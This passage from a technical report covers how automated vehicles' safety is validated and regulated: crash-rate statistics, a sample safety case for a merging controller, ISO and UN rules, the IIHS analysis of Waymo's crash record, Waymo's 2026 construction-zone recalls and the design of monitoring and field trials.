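Liu and colleagues later used accelerated tests to estimate that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles in a simulated town, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also exposed a fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the fault. Autoware is a research platform, so its estimated crash rate is weak evidence of how safe commercial robotaxis are.

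*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of two learned search methods on a commercial automated truck system. The methods found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. However, Rahmani and colleagues stress that finding failures is a different task from estimating risk. A search may find 50 ways to crash that would each occur once in a billion miles, or miss one that occurs once in a million miles. Searches can also produce situations that no real driver would create. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses data from real crashes to keep generated ones realistic.

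### How many miles would be enough

Road driving doesn't depend on simulated drivers, but it needs enormous distances. If a car has λ fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing none is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If automated cars drive *n* miles without an event, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on their event rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) show that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 45.35 million miles. To show a lower rate, automated cars must therefore drive about 3 × 45.35 = 136 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars that each drove 200 miles a day would need almost 19 years. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles.

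A car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its fatal crash rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 136 million miles without a fatal crash. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74 per cent.

The same data include about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, with no fatal crash. This puts the upper bound on the fatal crash rate at one per 17 million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Both figures exclude motorways, so they can't be used to assess motorway merging.

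It takes far fewer miles to show a lower rate of more frequent events. The human drivers in that study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so 0.74 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But a low rate of minor crashes does not prove a low rate of fatal ones, which often happen at higher speeds and in different ways.

### Software updates and new cities

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every mile comes from the same system in the same conditions. Suppose a fleet completes its 136 million miles over eight software versions, with 17 million miles on each. If an update can change the risk, only the last 17 million miles are evidence about the current version's risk. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate is then one per 5.7 million miles, eight times the human rate.

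Developers can reuse some of the earlier evidence if they show that the new version drives like the old one. They can run both versions on the same replays, merging matrix and accelerated tests, then examine every case where the two behave differently. This comparison is persuasive for a change to the passenger display but much weaker for a retrained prediction network, which may behave differently in situations the tests don't include.

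A new city causes a similar problem, because a car's average record across all cities can be good even if its record in the new one is bad. If 5 per cent of the 136 million miles were driven in the new city, and the car's fatal crash rate there were five times the human average, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of no fatal crash in that city. Lane markings, weather, driving habits and the human crash rate used for comparison all differ from place to place. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to deploy, or to other companies.

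*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) discusses statistical methods that account for different operating conditions instead of treating all miles alike. These methods need detailed logs of where and how the fleet drove. A developer who records only total mileage cannot later separate miles driven on wet motorway merges from those on dry city streets, or miles driven with different software versions.

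## Building the safety case and gaining approval

Before an automated car carries passengers, its developer has to persuade someone else that the test results show the car is acceptably safe. A safety case states a claim, the conditions in which it holds, and the argument and evidence for it. A regulator or an independent assessor can then challenge each step.

### A safety case for one merging controller

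In this example, a learned controller decides when an automated car moves from a ramp onto a motorway. A safety filter checks the controller's actions, and a roadside unit reports vehicles that have no radios. The developer claims that, with software version 12, the car causes at most one collision per million merges. The claim covers eight named ramps, each with at least 200 m of merging lane, when traffic is moving at up to 30 m/s and there is no snow, ice or dense fog.

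| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver behind responds late | The filter permits a merge only if that driver could wait 2 s and then avoid a collision by braking at 3 m/s² | The merging matrix, and recorded merges on the same ramps |
| The sensors miss a vehicle in the gap | Lidar and radar must both show the gap as empty | Replayed recordings, sorted by weather and vehicle type |
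| A roadside message is late or false | The car may reject a gap because of a message, but never accepts one that its own sensors cannot confirm | Replayed network delays, and runs with the radios off |
| No safe gap appears before the ramp ends | The car slows early and stops on the shoulder | Track tests from every permitted speed |
| A brake or computer fails during the merge | A second brake circuit or computer takes over | Track tests in which engineers disable each part in turn |

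The merging matrix alone can't support a claim of one collision in a million merges. Even if none of its 10,000 merges ended in a collision, they would only show a rate below about one in 3,300 by the 3/*n* rule. The claim also needs accelerated tests, whose results depend on how often real drivers behave dangerously.

The safety case therefore assumes that no more than one driver in 1,000 takes longer than 2 s to respond. If the driver behind is closing at 4 m/s, the filter requires a gap of 4 × 2 + 4² / (2 × 3) = 10.7 m. A driver who responds after 2.5 s has only 0.7 m left and will hit the merging car unless it accelerates away. Suppose the accelerated tests give 0.5 collisions per million merges, all involving responses slower than 2 s. If one driver in 200 takes that long, the rate rises to 2.5 per million and the claim fails.

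The network assumption is that the roadside unit's clock is correct to within 50 ms and that its messages arrive within 200 ms in 95 per cent of merges. The car discards messages that arrive later, which leaves it less time to match its speed to a gap, so it stops on the ramp more often. A wrong clock is more dangerous. If the unit's clock runs 400 ms fast, a message that is 500 ms old looks only 100 ms old, and the software places a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s 12 m behind its true position.

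If the car's merge helps to cause a collision, the developer withdraws the claim until engineers have found and fixed the reason. Under the merging matrix, the driver behind may have to brake harder than 3 m/s² in no more than 1 per cent of merges, or 20 in 2,000. The developer suspends merging, even without a collision, if the logs show 31 or more such cases in a batch of 2,000. A batch would reach that number just over 1 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 per cent, and about 94 per cent of the time if it were 2 per cent. The developer also needs new evidence before extending the claim to a new software version or a ninth ramp.

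### Which standard covers which failure

Suppose the car merges into a motorcycle that it failed to detect. Several standards and regulations could apply, depending on the cause.

| Cause | Document | What the maker should have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar's power supply fails | ISO 26262 | The car detects the fault and abandons the merge |
| Spray hides the motorcycle from a working lidar | ISO 21448 | The car recognises that it cannot see far enough and waits |
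| The training data contain few motorcycles | ISO/PAS 8800 | The data and tests cover the road users on these ramps |
| An attacker alters the detection software | UN Regulation No. 155 | The maker manages cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life |
| An update makes detection worse | UN Regulation No. 156 | The maker checks an update's effect on safety before sending it out |
| Nobody considered motorcycles at all | UL 4600 | The safety case is complete, and an independent assessor has checked it |

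ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) notes that the standard sorts hazards into four levels, from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether anyone could still control the outcome. Nobody inside a driverless car can take over, so a brake fault may need a higher level there than in an ordinary car.

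ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 adds methods for AI components, including how to choose training data and check a trained network. The hazards covered by the two standards can overlap. For example, a network may miss motorcycles in spray both because the lidar returns few points and because the training data lacked rain. A developer should make one team responsible for such hazards, or each team may assume the other has dealt with them.

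UL 4600 lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous product must cover and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no passing score for driving. Its third edition dates from 2023, ISO 26262's second edition from 2018, ISO 21448 from 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024. The safety case should name the edition of each document, because a later edition may add requirements.

A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, brings much of this together for Level 3 and 4 systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates it to 2025. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it covers design, testing and the period after deployment, but exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

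### Two UN instruments with different legal effects

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same requirements for automated driving systems in two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. It is a basis for type approval, in which a government authority checks a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. Parties to the agreement recognise one another's approvals, so once one party approves a vehicle, the maker can sell it in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

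The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave its expected start as about a month after the vote, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object.

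The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and does not provide for mutual recognition. Manufacturers cannot obtain approval under the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the forum established it on the day of the vote, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. Each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to notify the forum in writing if it finds that it cannot, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

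### What the UN rules require

A manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from design until the last car is taken out of service. Its own staff and outside auditors must review the system periodically, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley. For the merging controller, the system should specify who may switch off merging when the hard-braking trigger is reached, and how quickly.

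The maker must also submit a safety case for the driving system and support it with simulation, track tests and road tests. The maker has to show that its simulator is credible, including how the simulated drivers behave during merging. The authority can then run confirmatory tests. Guidance proposed by the European Commission in April 2026 would let the assessor choose tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For instance, an assessor could test the merging controller in fog to check that it does not merge.

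Sidley quotes the draft rules as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic, though a British proposal clarifies that a car may still join from a ramp even if others have to adjust their speed. Because the rules set no numerical performance limits, the developer has to justify its own limit of 3 m/s² on braking by the driver behind.

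If the system cannot continue driving, it must bring the car to what the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would require every system to aim for a safe stopping place after leaving its design domain, whether or not a person is available to take over. A car that always stopped in its lane when it lost its data link would probably not meet that requirement.

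Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and make it retrievable through an electronic interface. After deployment, the maker must monitor its fleet and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends.

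The general safety standard is performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group. The rules don't include a figure for that level. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers can choose their method and should explain how they selected any data on human drivers.

Whether an automated car counts as safer can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Human drivers in the data from Teoh and colleagues had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. If careless or impaired drivers covered a tenth of the distance but had a third of the crashes, the other drivers' rate would be 4.06 × ⅔ / 0.9 = 3.0. An automated car with 3.5 crashes per million miles would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

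The quotations come from the draft that governments and companies reviewed in early 2026. Most changes between April and June affected numbering and wording, but some concerned fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### Approval in four markets

The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The latest consolidated version dates from March 2026. The UN regulation should make it easier to sell the same vehicle outside the Union. But permission to sell a vehicle doesn't determine where it may operate without a driver, and the carmakers' association OICA has asked for the rules on use to be harmonised further.

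Britain also uses type approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements at that stage. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then adds British requirements for authorisation, operator licensing and supervision on the road. In July 2026 the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation needed to put the Act into practice.

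China, a party only to the 1998 agreement, published its mandatory national standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, five weeks after the UN vote. New vehicle types must comply from July 2027 and all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules built on the UN draft but added more detailed provisions.

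The United States has no type approval for vehicle safety. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects after sale. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes the difference as one of timing, since most of the burden of evidence falls before sale under type approval and after sale under self-certification.

Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, a requirement that a braking test meets more easily than a safety case. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year, and the guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). States still control much of what happens on the road, and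 California, not NHTSA, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

### Judging an argument instead of a test

Japan's representative explained to the forum in March 2026 that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach makes sense for a learned controller. If a regulator published 20 merging tests, a developer could train the controller on all 20 and learn little about how it would handle a twenty-first. A safety case also has to address hazards specific to the product, such as a ramp with a hidden approach, and stay valid after updates.

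The weakness of a safety case is that someone has to judge whether its argument is good enough. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a manufacturer's own unreviewed claim that its vehicle is safe. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the UN rules but objects that they give no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It also argues that process rules depend on the judgement of the people applying them, and that this remains subjective even with third-party review.

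The two organisations want different things, but both rightly complain that nobody has defined how to measure a competent and careful driver. The Alliance's point about subjectivity is a weaker argument for self-certification, because a company reviewing its own safety case also relies on judgement and has a financial interest in the result.

The instructions for assessors also have gaps. A British review of Regulation 185 found requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The working party planned for the forum to adopt its guidance document in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect. Until then, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one.

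Regulators that use fixed tests still depend on the manufacturer's evidence. Japan uses such tests for much of its type approval, but in 2024 several manufacturers admitted to irregularities in certification tests. Since April 2026, the transport ministry has also tested samples of production vehicles.

An assessor can depend less on the maker's evidence by choosing some of the tests. Suppose the controller has a weakness that affects 5 per cent of the merges within its design domain, and the maker's evidence leaves those merges out. If the assessor picks 20 merges at random, the chance that at least one exposes the weakness is 64 per cent, rising to 95 per cent with 60 merges. The maker must not know the selection in advance, and the assessor needs a simulator or track that can reproduce the weakness.

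Approval works best with fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything else. For example, the tests could require every merging controller to yield to a driver who speeds up, and to stop before the end of the ramp when no gap appears. A controller that fails either test should not be approved, however strong the rest of its safety case is.

Learned systems are harder to assess. In an end-to-end system, one network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions, so there may be no separate prediction or filter to examine. Japan has also raised concerns about reproducing such a system's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. The UN group will consider specific requirements in its second phase and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

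Model updates also complicate approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that makers have a system for managing AI data, training and changes, so that updated models would not need new approvals. This would save time, but a well-run process can still produce a worse network. A retrained merging controller should at least have to go through the fixed tests again, along with a new random selection of tests.

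### Who answers for a shared failure

Suppose a roadside unit detects a fast car approaching in the motorway lane. The network delivers the warning 500 ms late, the unit's clock is 400 ms fast, and the merging car relies on the message and pulls out. The organisations responsible for the network, the roadside unit and the merging car have all contributed to the resulting collision.

| Failure | Who answers for it | What remains unsettled |
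|---|---|---|
| The car merged without confirming the gap | The vehicle maker, to the approval authority | How much a separate software supplier shares |
| The message arrived late | The vehicle maker, for the car's response to the delay | What the network operator owes beyond its contract |
| The unit's clock was wrong | The vehicle maker, for trusting an unchecked clock | Whether the road authority is liable to people who rely on its messages |

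The vehicle maker appears in every row because the UN rules apply to vehicles and their makers. The working group listed connectivity and remote assistance among the subjects the first version did not address. The vehicle rules therefore don't oblige a mobile operator to deliver messages within 200 ms or a road authority to check its clocks. Britain has suggested that later rules might cover how a car performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

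It is reasonable to hold the maker responsible first, since it chose to rely on the link and can design the car to operate without it. But the maker cannot repair a faulty roadside unit, and if the rule makes it bear every cost, the other two have little reason to prevent the next failure.

The software may also come from a different company than the car. The UN group is considering whether authorities could approve a driving system separately, as they already do for tyres and lamps. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency say in a paper that this could avoid repeated assessments for different vehicles, but warn that legal responsibility could be unclear and that suppliers might withhold information. For example, if a supplier tested its merging controller with brakes that respond in 150 ms and the carmaker fitted brakes that take 300 ms, each could blame the other.

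Even after a vehicle is approved, national law determines who compensates the people it injures. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the automated vehicle's insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from others at fault. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under its recitals, makers are not responsible for faults in internet access itself, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may count as defective. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

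Anyone trying to recover money from a network operator or road authority has to prove what went wrong, but the UN rules require only the vehicle to record data. In this example, the faulty clock makes the 500 ms delay look like 100 ms, so the records would suggest that the network operator was not at fault and that the car had failed to respond to an up-to-date warning.

The parties can settle part of this by contract before the first merge. The road authority could check the unit's clock every hour against a common time source, and the operator could keep its delay records for a fixed period. If the car doesn't receive an hourly clock check, it should stop using that unit's messages. For each assumption, the safety case should name the organisation that checks it and the person who receives the alarm when it fails.

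## Monitoring crashes on public roads

Once an automated car is in service, researchers can check the predictions in its safety case against its crash record. The most useful independent test so far is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

### Turning incident reports into comparable crashes

NHTSA has required companies to report automated vehicles' crashes since 2021. For most of the study period, these reports covered any physical contact, however slight. Data on human drivers' crashes come from police reports, which leave out many minor crashes. Comparing the two sources directly would therefore make automated vehicles look more crash-prone than they are.

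Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, because companies filed updates and two firms sometimes had to report one crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The team then excluded 239 incidents for one or more of three reasons: 88 happened away from public roads, 76 were not crashes, and in 107 the automation was not engaged. They also excluded two incidents that had no usable description, which left 736.

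The three researchers then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They ignored the cost of the car's exposed sensors, which a light knock can ruin. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually did not count a complaint of pain if the person left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They rated 80 incidents as reportable, 79 as possibly reportable and 577 as too minor to report. To be cautious, they counted the first two groups, 159 crashes in all.

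These ratings are subjective, but the reports also recorded police involvement, which occurred in 68 per cent of the reportable cases, 42 per cent of the possible ones and 16 per cent of the minor ones, or about 180 incidents. Counting these incidents instead of those rated reportable would have raised the total by about an eighth. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, its crash rate would still be 64 per cent below the human rate.

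Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver. The data for human drivers combine mileage from the Federal Highway Administration with police-reported crashes from the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, in the years when Waymo drove there. The Waymo and human data both exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

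### The overall crash rate

Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million driverless miles, and human drivers covered about 222 billion. The crash rates per million miles are

$$\frac{64}{49.96} = 1.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{901{,}525}{221{,}992} = 4.06$$

Each rate counts vehicles, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, at 1.28 compared with 4.06.

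Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. A standard approximation for the 95 per cent confidence interval is to divide and multiply the ratio by 1.28 (*e* raised to the power 1.96/√64). This gives 0.25 to 0.40, the same interval the study reports.

Waymo and human drivers divided their mileage differently among the four cities, which could distort the total. If human drivers had covered 49.96 million miles, divided among the cities as Waymo's were, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67 per cent fewer, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference.

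### Striking and being struck

The results by crash type show how much of the benefit depends on other drivers. The third column below gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck another vehicle from behind | 2 | 21.7 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was struck from behind | 13 | 21.7 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
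| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 58.9 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 26.9 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The first two rows cover two-vehicle crashes, each with one striking and one struck vehicle, so the human rates in the two rows are equal. Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers. They were struck 40 per cent less often, but the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference. A Waymo car can help prevent being struck by braking early and gently, but it can't control whether the driver behind is paying attention.

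The struck-from-behind result also bears on *r*, the conflict rate used in the earlier calculation for human drivers when they follow an automated vehicle instead of another person. If crashes vary in proportion to conflicts, the best estimate of *r* for rear-end crashes is 0.60, and the interval excludes 1.4 and 2, which would cancel or reverse the early benefit. The estimate is rough because nobody recorded how often a car was close behind. Drivers may also adapt as they meet more automated cars.

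In 28 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was stationary before the impact. The researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10.

The cyclist result is too uncertain to interpret because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo's rate could be anywhere from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

### Results by city

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (approximate 95% interval) |
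|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.17–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.44–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.13–0.64) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.26–4.14) |

The intervals in this table use the same approximation as the overall result. The Austin crash counts are so small that they are nearly useless for judging safety. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two.

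San Francisco has the smallest clear benefit, but the comparison there probably understates it. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, where dense streets tend to have higher crash rates, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. The Phoenix comparison may overstate the benefit, because a lower reporting threshold puts more minor human crashes into the police data. Arizona's threshold was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

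### Injuries and empty cars

Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 81 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers, partly because driverless cars often travel with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty. When the car was empty, 81 per cent of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when it had passengers.

The study found 14 Waymo crashes with a known injury and seven in which injuries were uncertain. A simple adjustment, which assumes that crashes of empty cars would have been as harmful as those of occupied ones, raises the combined total from 21 to about 29. The resulting rate would still be 66 per cent below the human rate for the same categories, so empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

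### What the reports leave out

Companies must report crashes but not the distances their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the study's standard. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether that number is high for the distance its vehicles drove.

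The study's data also end in December 2024. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for company reports, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Later reports are therefore easier to compare with human drivers' crashes, but they can't be compared directly with earlier reports, since the number of reports could fall even if the cars crashed just as often.

Teoh and colleagues propose reporting monthly mileage for each location, split into driverless and supervised driving. They also propose giving each crash one primary record and a standard injury code. The record should state who or what was driving immediately before impact and distinguish remote driving from remote advice. Researchers now have to read hundreds of partly redacted descriptions, which will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system is not good enough to monitor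 a large expansion continuously.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo has published more recent figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. They include Atlanta as well as the four cities in the IIHS study.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
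| An airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The airbag figures are a useful check on the injury results because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Unlike the IIHS method, Waymo's gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most and, for injuries, assumes that human drivers fail to report 32 per cent of crashes. This correction is reasonable, but it comes from a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent. Waymo says that its cars spared at least 841 people from injury, based on 841 fewer injury crashes. Without the correction, the difference would be about 510 crashes.

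The injury rate of 0.67 and the 0.28 in the IIHS study were counted differently. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers left out incidents that they thought a person would not report. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that Waymo's cars became more dangerous.

Among the main crash types, rear-end crashes still show the smallest reduction. Waymo reports 88 involving an injury, compared with 169 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 48 per cent. For collisions at junctions, the reduction is 96 per cent. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The figures include both crashes in which the Waymo vehicle hit the vehicle ahead and those in which it was hit from behind. If most are still of the second kind, as in the earlier data, further reductions will depend partly on the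 people driving behind Waymo's vehicles.

The newer data also remove much of the uncertainty about cyclists, showing nine injury crashes involving them where 65 were expected. They include no separate result for deaths because even this distance is too short for a reliable comparison, as the earlier mileage calculation suggests. They also pool all software versions. Because they cover only surface streets, assessing Waymo's record on freeways requires separate evidence.

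### Repeated entries into construction zones

The recall evidence is much less favourable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's first failures in freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later incidents, drawing on the November recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
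| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway trips begin to resume |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight incidents involve closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more occur |

Before the June update, the software sometimes steered into a closed lane because it prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard. The update was supposed to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one.

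California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Three cars had entered a closure on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a rolling police roadblock. The recall documents date three entries to 9 November, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 entries to 5 November. The restriction remains until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

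Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November it announced two recalls (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Each apparently covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected the second fault with software. For the first, it had only stopped the cars from using freeways and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

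Earlier recalls also involved situations that seldom arise in ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off before it had finished signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

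Waymo's published crash rates exclude freeways, so the construction-zone entries could not have affected them. Even if the rates had included freeways, the entries would have changed the average very little.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in a month and enters closed lanes ten times. If each entry has a 2 per cent chance of injuring someone, the ten entries would cause 0.2 injury crashes on average. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, all other driving would cause 6.7 injury crashes. The entries therefore raise the total by 3 per cent, which is far too small to detect. Yet each entry carries as much injury risk as 30,000 miles of ordinary driving, and road workers bear much of that risk.

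The absence of collisions in October and November is only weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 24 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 11 entries. The evidence is weaker still because this calculation assumes the entries were independent. Several of these cars made the same mistake on the same day, and cars that share software can all misread the same row of cones.

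It is also unclear how much the June update helped. The recall reports describe 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The failure rate fell sharply if the cars passed three times as many freeway closures in the second period, but hardly changed if they passed the same number. Waymo hasn't published the number of closures its cars passed, and total mileage is a poor substitute.

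### Measuring the effect of 5G cooperation

These crash rates do not show whether 5G cooperation makes driving safer. Waymo's cars differ from human-driven ones in their sensors, software, maps and driving style, and these differences alone could account for a 68 per cent lower crash rate. Neither analysis separates miles by the state of the data link, or compares the same cars with and without messages from other vehicles or roadside units.

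A controlled comparison would use the same cars, software and roads. At each equipped junction, researchers could randomly choose the days on which cars act on roadside messages. On the other days, the cars would log the messages without acting on them. Randomising whole junctions by day is better than randomising individual cars, because one car's braking affects the vehicles behind it. The trial should count crashes and conflicts among all vehicles at the junction, including those without radios.

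This design measures the benefit of the messages. To measure what 5G itself adds, the trial needs a third group of days on which cars receive the same messages over LTE. Researchers should also record the share of vehicles that are connected, since a result when 5 per cent are connected may not apply when 50 per cent are.

The difficulty is the distance required. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two crash rates, λ₁ and λ₂, each group needs about

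$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

million miles. If cooperation lowered a rate of 1.28 by a fifth, to 1.02, each group would need about 276 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's entire published driverless distance through June 2026. Near misses that are 100 times as common would reduce this to about 2.8 million miles. Such a trial is feasible for a large fleet, but it would show fewer near misses, and researchers would still have to establish that crashes fall with them.

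### A monitoring procedure

An operator can't wait for its fleet to drive hundreds of millions of miles before acting on a fault. It needs records that reveal a problem early and limits set in advance. The following procedure would work for a fleet that uses roadside messages.

1. Record exposure every day. This means miles by city, road type and weather, with separate totals for occupied and empty cars. Count the difficult situations too, such as merges, closed lanes, flooded roads and stopped school buses.
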